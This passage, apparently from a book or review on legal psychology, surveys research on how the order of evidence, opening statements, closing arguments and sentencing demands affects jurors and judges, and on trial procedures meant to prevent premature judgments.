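The strength of the last item clearly mattered in Schweitzer and Nuñez's experiments. Price and Dahl (2014) also found that strong evidence had more influence when it came last, in a case with an alibi and an eyewitness. Enescu and Kuhn intended the teacher to be a stronger defence witness than the friend, and only the teacher produced a recency effect. Yet the judges' ratings of the witnesses did not predict how much their position mattered. The recency effect may have occurred because the teacher directly contradicted the expert about whose car was involved, whereas the friend told a separate story about breakfast. Testimony that directly answers earlier evidence may benefit most from coming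 after it.

The belief-adjustment model implies that longer cases should move the result towards primacy. Experiments have barely tested this. Schweitzer and Nuñez increased the evidence from four items to six and found no primacy, but six is still very few for a trial.

Early evidence can also influence jurors in ways that don't show in the final verdict. Charman and colleagues gave participants DNA and alibi evidence in different orders. The first item affected how participants evaluated the second, but not vice versa. The second item still had more impact on the overall judgment of guilt. Charman and colleagues suggest that an existing belief biases the evaluation of each item, while recency affects how people combine the items into a judgment. This would explain how a juror can show predecisional distortion and still end up favouring the side that presented last. The idea needs more testing,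 since Price and Dahl found that recency also affected the evaluation of individual items, and the Maastricht students' importance ratings showed no order effect.

### From twenty minutes to several days

The most obvious difference between a real trial and these experiments is length, which could increase or reduce recency. Maegherman and colleagues cite earlier research that found more recency when the interval between pieces of information was longer, and less when the interval between the last piece and the judgment was longer. In a trial, days may pass between the prosecution's main witnesses and the defence's, which favours more recency. Closing arguments, the judge's instructions and deliberation then separate the last witness from the verdict, which favours less. Nobody knows which interval matters more over a two-week trial, because the laboratory studies are so much shorter.

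Information that arrives before the first witness can also influence the verdict. In a study by Schünemann, judges who had received more incriminating information before a trial were more likely to convict than judges who had received less, although both groups had the same case file. Dutch judges prepare from a file that consists mainly of incriminating material. Juries receive no such file, but two thirds of Weld and Roff's listeners leaned towards guilt after hearing only the charge. A recency effect among the witnesses would not contradict this, because experiments that compare two orders of witnesses give everyone the same charge beforehand.

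The recent experiments also leave out deliberation, in which one juror may remember an early witness whom another has forgotten. Deliberation helps less with a bias that all the jurors share, and they may share an order effect because they all heard the evidence in the same order.

Deliberation can amplify a bias that jurors share. Suppose the order of the evidence raises each of twelve jurors' chance of favouring conviction before deliberation from 45% to 55%. If they form their opinions independently, the chance that at least seven favour conviction rises from 26% to 53%. If early majorities usually prevail, a ten-point effect on individuals would become a much larger effect on juries. Deliberation might instead weaken the effect if jurors go back through the evidence from the beginning, and the experiments on individuals don't show which outcome is more common.

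If a recency effect does remain after all this, it would help the defence in the evidence phase of an ordinary trial, because the defence's witnesses testify second. It would help less when the defence calls few witnesses or ends with a weak one, and the prosecution may still call rebuttal witnesses.

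## Opening statements, closing arguments and the last word

Most experiments on the order of evidence leave out the lawyers' speeches. These speeches are not evidence, so if an eyewitness testifies that the accused was at the house and the prosecutor says the same, a juror following Bayes' rule would give the prosecutor's remark a likelihood ratio of 1. But jurors also have to work out how dozens of pieces of evidence fit together, and a lawyer can explain this in a speech.

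### A story before the evidence

In opening statements at Donald Trump's 2024 hush-money trial in New York, the prosecutor described "a criminal conspiracy and fraud" to corrupt the 2016 presidential election, and Trump's lawyer replied that there was nothing wrong with trying to influence an election (Cyprus Mail, *As lawyers in Trump’s hush money case know well*, 2024). Testimony about efforts to influence the election would fit both accounts, as part of a crime in one and as acceptable conduct in the other. In the story model's terms, the openings offered jurors rival goals to connect the same events before they heard the evidence.

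If jurors adopt the first account they hear and fit later testimony into it, opening statements should produce a primacy effect. In 1940, Weld and Danzig found signs of this in a civil case. According to The Jury Expert's *The Influence of Jurors Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011), the plaintiff's opening inclined jurors to hold the defendant liable, much as a witness for the plaintiff would have. Jurors made up their minds early, and the remaining testimony mostly changed how certain they were.

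Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) tested opening statements in a simulated criminal trial. Each side's opening was either brief or extensive, with the extensive version previewing the evidence and explaining how it would support that side. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, an extensive prosecution opening produced more guilty verdicts when the defence's opening was also extensive, while an extensive defence opening produced fewer only when the prosecution's was brief. Together, these results imply that convictions were lower in just one of the four combinations, when an extensive defence opening followed a brief prosecution one.

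This pattern fits the idea that jurors adopt the first full account they hear. When both openings are brief, that account comes from the prosecution's witnesses. According to The Jury Expert, participants who heard an extensive prosecution opening also leaned strongly towards guilt early in the trial and kept that view throughout. Most experiments that ask for judgments during a trial show a recency effect, with later evidence carrying more weight, so an opening story may withstand later evidence better than an early witness does.

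The defence can therefore lose something by postponing its opening statement. In the 1985 experiment by Wells and colleagues, an early opening statement helped the defence, most of all when it came before the prosecution's.

Later experiments gave more mixed results. Park, Feigenson and Cheng studied opening statements that described a video the mock jurors would see later. When the prosecution described the video, the mock jurors held the defendant more responsible for a driver's death, but their verdicts did not change. The defence's description had no comparable effect. The prosecution's description may have had more effect because it came first or because its wording was stronger.

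Kassin, Reddy and colleagues (1990) showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence and gave them one side's explanation either before or after it. People who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more by an explanation that came beforehand, while others were influenced more by one that came afterwards. If this holds in court, opening statements and closing arguments may work best on different jurors.

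### Have jurors decided by then?

Trial lawyers often claim that 80% to 90% of jurors have decided the case by the end of the opening statements. Some attribute the figure to *The American Jury*, a large 1966 study. According to *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements*, a page by the litigation consultancy IMS Legal, one of the study's authors later wrote an article denying that the figure came from the book. He pointed out that the words "opening statement" appear nowhere in its 438 pages.

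For *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (1996), Diamond, Casper and colleagues studied people called for jury service at two Illinois courthouses. In one part of the study, 126 of them watched a videotaped hearing on whether a convicted murderer should receive the death penalty. The researchers stopped the tape after each opening, witness and closing, and again after the judge's instructions, to ask for a tentative vote. According to *Opening Statement*, a lawyers' guide, 70% of the jurors formed a view after the openings and kept it until the end.

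Even if 70% of jurors do vote for the side they favoured after the openings, the openings did not necessarily decide those votes. An accurate opening describes the evidence to come, so a juror convinced by the opening will probably find the evidence convincing too. Some votes would also match by chance. If jurors split evenly after the openings and again at the end, and the two votes were unrelated, half the jurors would still vote the same way both times. The 30% who changed their minds are also more than enough to change the result of a close case.

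Diamond and colleagues conclude that lawyers contribute to a trial's outcome but do not determine it alone. In the main study, they searched the transcripts of 94 deliberations and found 379 mentions of the lawyers, about four per jury. Only 6% to 7% of these were about the lawyers' personal qualities, and more were about the substance of the case. The count understates the lawyers' influence, because a juror can adopt a lawyer's argument without saying where it came from.

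### Who closes last

Legal systems that all presume the accused innocent order the closing arguments differently.

| System | Order of closing arguments | Last party to speak |
|---|---|---|
| United States federal courts | Prosecution, defence, prosecution's rebuttal | Prosecution |
| England and Wales | Prosecution, defence | Defence |
| Germany | Prosecution, defence, then any further replies | Defendant |

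The German code of criminal procedure guarantees the defendant the last word, and the courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. According to Engel and colleagues, if the prosecution responds to the defence's closing argument, the defence lawyer may speak again and the prosecution may not. The defendant can use the last word to go over all the evidence again, or even to introduce new evidence. This is meant to prevent anyone from influencing the court after the defendant has spoken. In England, the defence gives its closing speech after the prosecution, and the judge then sums up the evidence for the jury.

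In most Western countries, the defence recommends a sentence after the prosecution does. According to *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005), this order is meant to balance the two sides' influence on the judge, and it follows the principle that doubt should favour the accused.

American lawyers usually justify the prosecution's rebuttal by arguing that the side with the burden of proof should speak both first and last. The committee behind Rule 29.1 argued that defendants should know the prosecution's actual case before replying, but that only explains why the prosecution should speak first. The English and German orders also give defendants this knowledge.

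### For and against the rebuttal

The best argument for the prosecutor's rebuttal is that the defence needs only to raise a doubt and can raise a new one in its closing argument, and the prosecutor cannot answer every possible doubt in advance. If the defence lawyer misstates the testimony and nobody may reply, the jury may acquit because of the mistake. The government generally cannot appeal an acquittal, whereas a convicted defendant can appeal over an improper rebuttal.

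Opponents can answer that the burden of proof determines how strong the evidence must be and does not entitle anyone to an extra speech. English and German prosecutors also bear a heavy burden, and they win convictions without speaking last. The rebuttal also gives the prosecution both the first and the last word, which was Lawson's concern in 1968. And it tempts a prosecutor to save a strong argument until the defence can no longer respond, as the prosecutors in *United States v. Smith* did with their entire closing argument.

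One side has to speak last, so a rule can only decide which side gets the advantage. Legal systems generally treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, which favours giving the defence the last word. Engel and colleagues make a similar argument from the presumption of innocence, but their experiments included no lawyers' speeches and so provide only indirect support. Engel and colleagues also acknowledge that the long presentation of evidence in a real trial might neutralise any effect of the order of closing arguments.

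### What the last word consists of

Besides recency and the unanswered reply, the last-word advantage may include the freedom to exaggerate without fear of correction. Experiments could measure the three gains separately:

| Possible gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Recency | Jurors hear two closing arguments, recorded separately, in one order or the other |
| Reply | The second lawyer either hears the first closing argument before speaking or does not |
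| Overclaiming | The final speaker either expects an answer or does not, and independent readers count the claims that go beyond the evidence |

The recency effect is probably weaker for closing arguments than for witnesses, because the two sides' speeches usually come within hours of each other and jurors have less time to forget the first. A 1969 experiment by Stone suggests that even a strong final speech has limited influence. Mock jurors read one side's case and then the other's, giving a tentative verdict after each, and everyone finished with the same forceful speech for the prosecution. The side whose case they had read first still had a clear advantage.

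In Insko's 1962 experiment, mock jurors received a statement from each side. The researcher varied the order of the statements and whether each one addressed the other side's evidence or only made its own case. The second side gained when it answered the first side's evidence and the first side had ignored the second's. When jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, a first side that addressed the opposing evidence gained over a second side that did not. Recency alone would have favoured the second speaker in both situations, so addressing the opponent's evidence seems to matter more than speaking last, though the last speaker has the best chance of giving a complete reply.

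It is harder to judge how far the final speaker can overclaim. The jurors have heard the testimony, the opposing lawyer can object, and the judge can intervene. These checks work better against an invented fact than against an exaggeration, such as calling a hesitant expert certain. In *Opening Statements in a Jury Trial*, Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (1981) studied openings that promise more than the evidence can show. An opponent can point out a broken promise in the closing argument, but has no chance to answer an exaggeration in the final rebuttal. A similar experiment could end a trial transcript with an exaggerated closing argument and let only some of the mock jurors read a correction. Designers of sequential AI debate have to deal with the same incentive to exaggerate in whichever debater speaks last.

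Court records could show the combined size of all three gains. A state that changed its order for all trials would be a better natural experiment than North Carolina's rule, because researchers could compare conviction rates before and after the change. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the conviction rate from 70% to 65%, they would need about 1,400 trials from each period. Plea bargains would complicate the comparison, since a rule that helped the defence might also change which cases went to trial.

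### When the first number pulls the second

In a German criminal trial, each side can demand a specific sentence in its closing argument. The prosecution makes its demand first, which could give it an advantage through *anchoring*, the tendency of a numerical judgment to move towards a number the person has just considered. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe the classic demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People who saw 65 then gave an average estimate of 45%, and those who saw 10 gave an average of 25%.

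Englich and colleagues tested whether the prosecution's demand anchors the defence as well as the judge. In the first of the study's two parts, described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), legal professionals acting as defence lawyers read about an alleged rape, the relevant law and the prosecutor's demand, which was either 12 or 34 months in prison. Their own recommendations ranged from acquittal to 30 months, and those who had seen the higher demand recommended longer sentences. None said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor's figure, and many described strategies with the opposite aim, such as asking for the lowest possible sentence.

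In the second part, German judges and prosecutors read the same case as if they were the trial judge. Each saw the prosecutor's demand and the defence recommendation that a participant in the first part had made in response to it. Their sentences ranged from six months on probation to 48 months in prison, and were longer when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months. In a statistical analysis, the defence's recommendation accounted for most of this effect. Experience with criminal cases made the participants more confident but did not significantly reduce the effect. On this evidence, speaking second can hurt the defence, because its lawyer starts from the prosecution's figure without realising it.

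An earlier experiment by Englich and Mussweiler suggests how large the direct effect on judges is. Judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience gave sentences almost 8 months longer after considering a demand of 34 months than after considering one of 12. That is more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands, even though the demands came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

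Englich and her colleagues argue that anchors influence sentences by bringing certain facts to mind. A judge who considers whether 34 months is right thinks of facts that would justify it, such as the defendant's use of force. They tested this with a shoplifting case in which participants rolled loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand at three or nine months. Those who rolled nine were quicker to classify incriminating words as incriminating. In a similar dice experiment, 79% of participants said the number had been irrelevant to their decision, but those with the higher roll still gave longer sentences.

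If the first number influences the sentence this strongly, the defence should benefit from going first. Englich reports that it did in experiments that presented the same two demands in either order. In a rape case, judges gave lower sentences when the defence's demand came first. In a shoplifting case, the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect when it came second.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, found no such benefit in a larger experiment whose analysis they had registered in advance. They gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter case with both closing arguments, printed on two sides of one sheet. The students' average sentences, in months, were:

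| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence when the prosecution spoke first | Sentence when the defence spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89 | 88 |
| 153 | 75 | 103 | 103 |
| 153 | 27 | 85 | 86 |

Both demands affected the sentence, but their order did not. The average sentence was nearly eight years, and it differed between the two orders by less than a month, with a margin of about 4.5 months either way. Sentences varied more when the demands were further apart, so each student was probably influenced by one demand or the other instead of averaging the two. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing recency in closing arguments, and it found no recency effect. The students could turn back to the first speech, which may have weakened any effect of order, but judges can also consult their notes.

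Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that the order of the demands does not put the defence at an unfair disadvantage. Their result is evidence against a direct advantage for the side that makes its demand first. But they wrote the defence's demands themselves, so the experiment could not test whether a real defence lawyer would ask for a longer sentence after hearing the prosecution's demand. They doubt that the prosecution's demand would influence experienced lawyers, although it did influence the legal professionals in the 2005 study. They estimate that each extra month the prosecution demanded added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month the defence demanded added about 0.37. If the prosecution asked for 22 more months, the sentence would rise by about 6 months directly. If this also led the defence to ask for, say, 8 more months, the sentence would rise by about another 3.

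Some of this influence may be reasonable. A judge who is unsure of the usual sentence can learn something from a prosecutor who handles many similar cases. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a 2015 experiment by Glöckner and Englich in which relevant demands produced anchoring and clearly irrelevant ones produced none, which conflicts with the dice results. They also point out that many earlier experiments asked participants whether the demand was too high or too low before asking for a sentence. That question may strengthen anchoring, and judges don't have to answer it.

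These findings do not transfer directly to a guilty verdict. The facts of a crime do not determine an exact number of months within the long range of possible sentences, so any suggested figure gives the judge a starting point. Jurors choose a verdict from a few options that the law defines, and they can compare the story with each one. In most American trials the jury does not choose the sentence, so the prosecutor does not suggest a number of months to it.

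Civil juries do often decide the amount of damages, and Englich reviews studies in which larger requests led to larger awards. A number can affect estimates of damages even when it doesn't come from either side's argument. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges estimated damages for a serious injury. Those who had first ruled on whether the case met a $75,000 minimum gave an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. Numbers can also affect decisions that aren't numerical. In some of the personal injury studies, a larger request also made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury.

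## Trial procedures meant to stop jurors settling on a story too early

Someone has to speak first in a trial and someone has to speak last, but a judge can still change what jurors know and do in between. American courts began to try this in earnest in the 1990s. In 1994 an Arizona committee of judges, lawyers, court administrators and former jurors proposed 55 changes to the state's jury system, and other states ran pilot projects of their own. Dann and Hans (2004), in *Recent Evaluative Research on Jury Trial Innovations*, explain the reasoning. Traditional procedure often seems to assume that jurors are blank slates until deliberation begins, but they actually form opinions as the trial goes on, so courts should help them to do it well. (Dann, a trial judge, had chaired the Arizona committee.)

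Most tests of these procedures were surveys of whether jurors, judges and lawyers found them helpful. Some measured what jurors remembered or understood, but very few measured whether jurors had settled on a verdict before hearing both sides. A juror can follow every witness and still have picked a side by the second day, so good results on understanding don't show that a procedure stopped jurors from deciding early.

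### Asking for an open mind

The simplest procedure is an admonition, in which the judge tells jurors at the start of the trial, and often at each recess, not to make up their minds until they have heard everything. Arizona's standard instruction adds that deciding earlier would be "unfair and unwise". But an admonition gives jurors no method for staying undecided, and in the experiments by Simon and colleagues, students who were waiting to decide still showed coherence shifts.

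The admonition does seem to affect what jurors say. For *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003) videotaped 50 civil trials in Tucson and all the jurors' conversations in the jury room. In 13 of them, the judge told jurors not to discuss the case until the end. No juror in these 13 trials stated a view on the verdict early, except on one jury that the bailiff had mistakenly told to begin deliberating. But the jurors knew about the cameras, and they may have had leanings they kept to themselves.

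A judge can also warn jurors specifically about first impressions. In the study Lawson described, such a warning somewhat reduced a primacy effect. The warning helps only if jurors would otherwise give too much weight to what they heard first. Most experiments with trial evidence have instead found recency effects, which a warning against early evidence could make worse. A judge cannot know which effect a particular trial will produce.

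An instruction to *consider the opposite* does not depend on knowing this, and it gives people something to do. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students still favoured the study they already agreed with when asked to be as unbiased as possible, but not when asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

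A judge could ask jurors to do something similar, or to construct the best story they can for the side they are not favouring. The story model gives some reason to expect this to help, since jurors who considered only one story were very certain of extreme verdicts. But it could backfire. Pennington and Hastie's students were more confident when they had two clear stories, and McKenzie and his co-authors found that a weak case for one side can make people surer of the other. A juror who builds a weak rival story may therefore treat its weakness as further proof for the side they already favour. The idea is promising, but it seems to have had little testing on jurors.

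### The law before the evidence

Judges usually explain the law at the end of a trial, so the most organised account jurors have while listening to the witnesses comes from a lawyer. If the judge explains the law first, jurors also have a neutral framework and can notice when a persuasive story is missing something the law requires.

ForsterLee and Horowitz tested early instruction on the law in mock trials of complex tort cases (civil claims for harm), using adults eligible for jury service. According to Dann and Hans, the jurors who heard the law first scored significantly better on recall and comprehension. The researchers concluded that knowing the law had helped these jurors organise the facts as they heard them. This is reasonably good evidence that early instruction improves understanding. The evidence from real courts is mostly about juror satisfaction. In a Tennessee pilot project,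 98% of jurors found early instructions helpful, and in Los Angeles 98% of 200 jurors rated them very positively.

The Tucson recordings contain some evidence that early instruction could prevent premature judgments. In two car accident cases, jurors assumed during the trial that the injured person could win only if the other driver was entirely to blame. Some made comments like "they're both responsible, so why don't we just send them home?" They learned only at the end that they could divide the blame, and both juries found for the defendant, though the judges would have awarded some damages. In two similar cases, the lawyers explained shared fault in their opening statements. These jurors also stated views on the verdict early, but both juries divided the blame. Four cases can't establish a cause, but they show how jurors can misunderstand what they have to decide before they reach a verdict.

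Early instruction might also speed up a premature judgment. In the story model, jurors cannot match a story to a verdict until they know what the verdict requires. A juror who knows this from the start can do so as soon as the first side's story seems complete. ForsterLee and Horowitz's recall and comprehension scores do not measure whether jurors judge too early.

In long trials, some American judges also let the lawyers make short statements between witnesses, explaining how the testimony fits their case. In principle this helps the defence most, because the defence can offer another reading of the prosecution's evidence before calling its own witnesses. Each statement also follows one witness and precedes the next, so it could suit both jurors who respond more to an explanation before testimony and those who respond more to one afterwards. But the statements are still advocacy, so they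 could strengthen a juror's leaning as easily as weaken it, and there is little direct evidence about which happens.

### Notes and written questions

Notes could help stop jurors settling on a story too early by preserving details that do not fit it. Without notes, a juror who has started to favour one side may forget or misremember the other side's details.

*Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall* (Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson, 1994) found that mock jurors who took notes remembered more of the trial. Its participants were 128 college students, who have more practice at taking notes than most jurors, but ForsterLee and Horowitz found a benefit among jury-eligible adults too. Juries that took notes recognised more facts from the case and were better at rejecting statements that had never been in the evidence. The second result is the most relevant here, because jurors in Pennington and Hastie's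 1988 study falsely remembered statements that fitted the story they had chosen. However, jurors who reject false statements may still have chosen a side early.

Taking notes can help memory because writing something down makes a person process it more deeply, and because the notes can be reread later. Lorek (2019) cites two studies in which access to their notes did not significantly improve mock jurors' recall of the trial, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the writing. This matters because a juror who already has a leaning takes notes under its influence, and only rereading them could show the juror a detail the story left out.

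The best evidence from real trials comes from two studies by the psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod. *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (1988) randomly varied whether jurors in 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin could take notes and whether they could ask witnesses questions. *Trial Complexity* (1994) did the same in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in state and federal courts around the country. Jurors, judges and lawyers filled in questionnaires.

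Dann and Hans summarise these experiments' findings on notes. Two thirds of the jurors who could take notes did so, and they were somewhat more satisfied with the trial, but there was no clear evidence that they remembered it better. The fears about notes also proved unfounded. The notes were generally accurate and did not favour either side, distract jurors or give note-takers undue influence during deliberation.

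Jurors who can question witnesses may not need to guess at what is missing from a story. When a story lacks a motive or a link between two events, jurors fill the gap themselves, as the two jurors in the Johnson case did with opposite results. To ask a question, a juror writes it down, the judge checks that the law allows it, often after consulting the lawyers, and the witness then answers.

Jurors who are allowed to ask questions do so sparingly in most courts. According to The Jury Expert, jurors in Heuer and Penrod's experiments asked an average of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, less than one an hour, and those who could ask felt better informed. In the Tucson trials, 47 of the 50 juries asked at least one question. Some of the questions that judges disallowed tested a story's plausibility, such as whether another passenger in the car would also have been hurt.

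Jurors can find a trial procedure helpful even when it doesn't measurably improve their understanding. Dann, Hans and a colleague staged 60 mock jury trials of an armed robbery with disputed DNA evidence. Of the 400 jurors who could take notes, 89% said that notes had helped them remember or understand the evidence, and nearly three quarters of those who could ask questions said that this had helped them understand it. But neither procedure by itself reliably improved jurors' scores on objective questions about the DNA evidence. Scores did improve when jurors received notebooks with a glossary, a checklist and copies of the experts' slides.

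Critics of juror questions worry that a juror who questions a witness stops being neutral. One contributor to a debate in Judicature (2016) argued that this danger is real and that experiments have missed it because it is hard to detect. The question about the other passenger could have come from a juror testing the plaintiff's story or from one who had already rejected it. Most lawyers and judges do not see a systematic advantage for either side. In a Colorado study of 239 criminal trials, only 16% of judges and 23% of lawyers thought that jurors' questions had helped the prosecution meet its burden of proof. But asking questions could reinforce a juror's own early leaning without helping one side overall, and neither opinion surveys nor comprehension tests would reveal this.

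### Letting jurors talk before the end

In 1995 Arizona began letting jurors in civil trials discuss the evidence during recesses, provided all of them were present and they reserved judgment on the outcome. Colorado, Indiana and North Dakota later allowed similar discussions, and Indiana extended them to criminal trials.

Supporters argue that early discussion lets jurors correct one another's mistakes while the testimony is fresh, before a misunderstanding affects how they interpret the next witness. A juror who already leans towards one side may also learn that others see the evidence differently. Opponents reply that people find it harder to abandon an opinion once they have stated it in front of others. The person suing, the *plaintiff*, presents evidence first, so early discussion might commit the jury to the plaintiff's story before the defence has called a witness.

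*Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, by Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, reported the first field experiment on the rule. Four Arizona courts randomly assigned 161 civil trials to either allow or forbid discussion. Jurors reported afterwards when they had started leaning to one side, whether they had changed their minds and when they had decided. The two groups gave similar answers, and their verdicts agreed with the judge's view equally often.

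These results make a large effect less likely, but the experiment was not very sensitive. In 31% of the trials that allowed discussion, the jury never discussed the evidence, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The answers about timing also depended on memory, and Holyoak and Simon's students remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their final ones than they had been. Both groups would have made this mistake, so it more likely hid a difference than created one.

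The Tucson recordings don't depend on jurors' memories. Diamond and colleagues examined recordings of 35 juries that were allowed to discuss the case during the trial and found 201 explicit statements about what the verdict should be. Thirteen juries made none, and on each of the others, between one and seven jurors made at least one. Verdict statements occurred in 11% of the ten-minute periods in which jurors could have talked.

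These statements don't fit well with the worry about the plaintiff's advantage. Of those about liability, 89 favoured the defendant and 34 the plaintiff. About four fifths of all verdict statements came after a defence witness had testified. Some juries did judge very early, but not always for the side they had heard. In one car accident case, the jurors had heard only the plaintiff's witnesses when they called the case a "waste of time" and asked whether they could reach a verdict or throw it out.

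Jurors did little to enforce the rules on one another. They reminded the group to wait 31 times, in 12 of the 22 cases with verdict statements, and these reminders did not always end the conversation. They also often talked while some jurors were out of the room. The recordings therefore confirm part of the opponents' argument, that letting jurors discuss the evidence leads some of them to announce conclusions even though the judge has told them not to.

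To find out whether jurors kept the positions they had announced, the researchers compared these with what the same jurors said in deliberation. On 8 of 19 juries, at least one juror who had taken a position on liability during the trial had changed it by the first time they gave a view in deliberation. By the final vote, this was true of 11 of 20 juries. Announcing a position did not keep every juror to it, but nobody knows how many would have changed their minds if they had kept quiet, because there is no record of the silent juries' early views.

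The researchers also asked the judges what verdict they would have given. The table shows how often the jury agreed with the judge, among juries that could discuss the case and whose judge answered.

| Early verdict statements | Juries | Juries that agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| 1 to 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 or more | 10 | 6 |

Diamond and colleagues see little evidence here that early statements distorted verdicts. The numbers are small, but the pattern deserves more attention than they give it. If early statements were unrelated to disagreement, four or more of the five disagreements would fall in the bottom row only about 2% of the time. This doesn't show that the early statements caused the disagreements. Two of the four in that row were the shared-fault cases, where jurors had misunderstood the law, and the judges considered the other two evenly balanced. Judges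 and juries disagree more often in balanced cases, which may also give jurors more to argue about.

The recordings better support the claim that discussion improves understanding. In one of five complex trials the researchers examined closely, jurors who asked about or disputed a fact ended up with the correct answer in 89 of 95 exchanges. Jurors who could discuss the evidence also rated experts as easier to understand, at 5.35 out of 7 compared with 4.65 for other jurors. But 64% of the exchanges in the five trials concerned what to infer from the facts, such as whether a witness was credible or why someone had acted, so the jurors were building stories together as well as checking their memories.

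The strongest evidence that discussing a case during the trial biases jurors comes from a laboratory experiment by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018). They gave mock juries a civil case, let some of them discuss it once, between the plaintiff's evidence and the defence's, and varied whether each side's strong evidence came early or late. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, the rate of plaintiff verdicts differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that had this discussion and juries that did not. Jurors who had the discussion gave more weight to the evidence that came afterwards, a recency effect, rather than committing to what they had already heard.

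Kerr and Jung suggest that jurors treated the earlier evidence as "already covered" and spent their deliberation on the rest. This resembles the evaluation bias in the Polish experiment, where rating the first half of a case increased the influence of the second half. In both studies, a procedure that made people process early evidence more thoroughly reduced its effect on the final judgment.

The Tucson juries did not show this bias, but the study was too small to rule it out. Plaintiffs won 64% of the 28 randomly assigned cases in which jurors could discuss the evidence and 67% of the 12 in which they could not. The margin of error on that difference is about 32 percentage points either way. Kerr and Jung point out that a recency effect would leave the overall win rate unchanged if the later evidence favoured the plaintiff in some trials and the defendant in others.

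Even a bias that ran in both directions should make juries disagree with judges more often, but the field experiment with 161 trials found no such increase. One likely reason for the conflict is that Arizona jurors could talk at every recess, so no single discussion divided the trial into evidence they had covered and evidence they had not. Kerr and Jung accept that regular discussions might produce less bias, but they would keep the traditional ban until someone shows this. They doubt that a warning from the judge would help, because research on such instructions is discouraging.

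Courts have relied more on surveys. In a Colorado pilot of 53 trials, described in *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, the answers depended on who was answering:

| Group | Said discussion helped jurors understand the evidence | Said it encouraged jurors to decide early |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 93% | 14% |
| Judges | 67% | 10% |
| Lawyers | 34% | 37% |

The wording differed between groups, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Judges and lawyers do not see what happens in the jury room, and jurors are poor at reporting their own changes of mind. In a more recent survey, Colorado judges who had occasionally forbidden discussion said they did so because it would favour the plaintiff, which is the effect with the least support.

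### Changing the order of proof

The most radical proposals change the order of the evidence. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood, 2015) argues that people remember early proof more easily and then interpret new facts to fit the theory they have started to form, which favors the side that goes first. It proposes that a neutral person replace the two sides' opening statements with a single "statement of the dispute". That person could be the judge in a jury trial. In a trial without a jury, it could be another judicial officer, so that the person deciding the case does not also frame it.

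In most recent experiments, later evidence has carried more weight, so Spottswood's diagnosis is doubtful for trials as a whole. It is more plausible for opening statements, since an extensive prosecution opening seems to have had a lasting effect on mock jurors. A neutral statement would give jurors both stories at once, before they settle on either. But jurors may trust a judge's summary more than a lawyer's, so any slant in it could do more damage. Spottswood proposes trying the method in a random selection of jurisdictions and measuring outcomes, costs and litigants' satisfaction. That would provide much better evidence than another pilot survey.

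A court could also hear the evidence issue by issue. In a burglary trial, the jury might hear the eyewitness and the alibi witness on the same morning, and only later hear both sides on the stolen goods. Jurors would have less time to build on one side's account before hearing the other's, and each side could have the last word on some issues. But this would break up both sides' stories. Pennington and Hastie's experiment showed how much chronological order can help a side, so the procedure might hurt whichever side depended more on a continuous narrative. One issue also often bears on another, as the housemate's testimony does on the fingerprint, and some witnesses would have to testify several times.

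A simpler procedure is to have the sides alternate witness by witness. In the second study by Engel and colleagues, mixing the evidence gave a conviction rate about midway between those of the two one-sided orders. But when the Maastricht students saw an alternating sequence, their ratings still depended on which kind of item came last. Alternation shortens the final block of evidence but doesn't remove the advantage of going last.

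Expert witnesses are the easiest place to try a different order, because opposing experts usually address the same question. In an ordinary trial, days may pass between them, so jurors have to compare the second expert's testimony with their memory of the first's. Some courts, notably in Australia, instead hear the experts together, having them answer the same questions in turn and letting them challenge each other directly. Gertner and Sanders (2018), in *Alternatives to Traditional Adversary Methods of Presenting Scientific Expertise*, discuss several modest changes to how adversarial trials handle experts, which they think could make the results more accurate. Hearing experts together should give jurors less time to settle on the first explanation before they hear it challenged. However, courts have used the method mainly in cases that judges decide without a jury, so there is little evidence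 of how it affects jurors' first stories.

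## How juries deliberate: starting from the evidence or from a vote

Judges generally let jurors organise their own deliberations, including whether to talk or vote first. *Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, compared the two ways of starting using recordings of 69 mock juries. In *evidence-driven deliberation*, the jury discusses what happened and votes late. In *verdict-driven deliberation*, it votes early and then argues for and against verdicts.

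Starting with a vote and starting with the evidence were both common among the 69 juries described in *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries. Of these juries, 28% voted as soon as they entered the room, 35% discussed the evidence at length before voting, and 38% mixed the two approaches.

### One jury, two ways of starting

In a fuller version of the invented burglary case, an eyewitness places the accused at the house at ten o'clock, a friend gives him an alibi but is vague about when he went home, and the accused leaves town the next morning. As the jurors sit down, seven lean towards guilty, three towards not guilty, and two are undecided.

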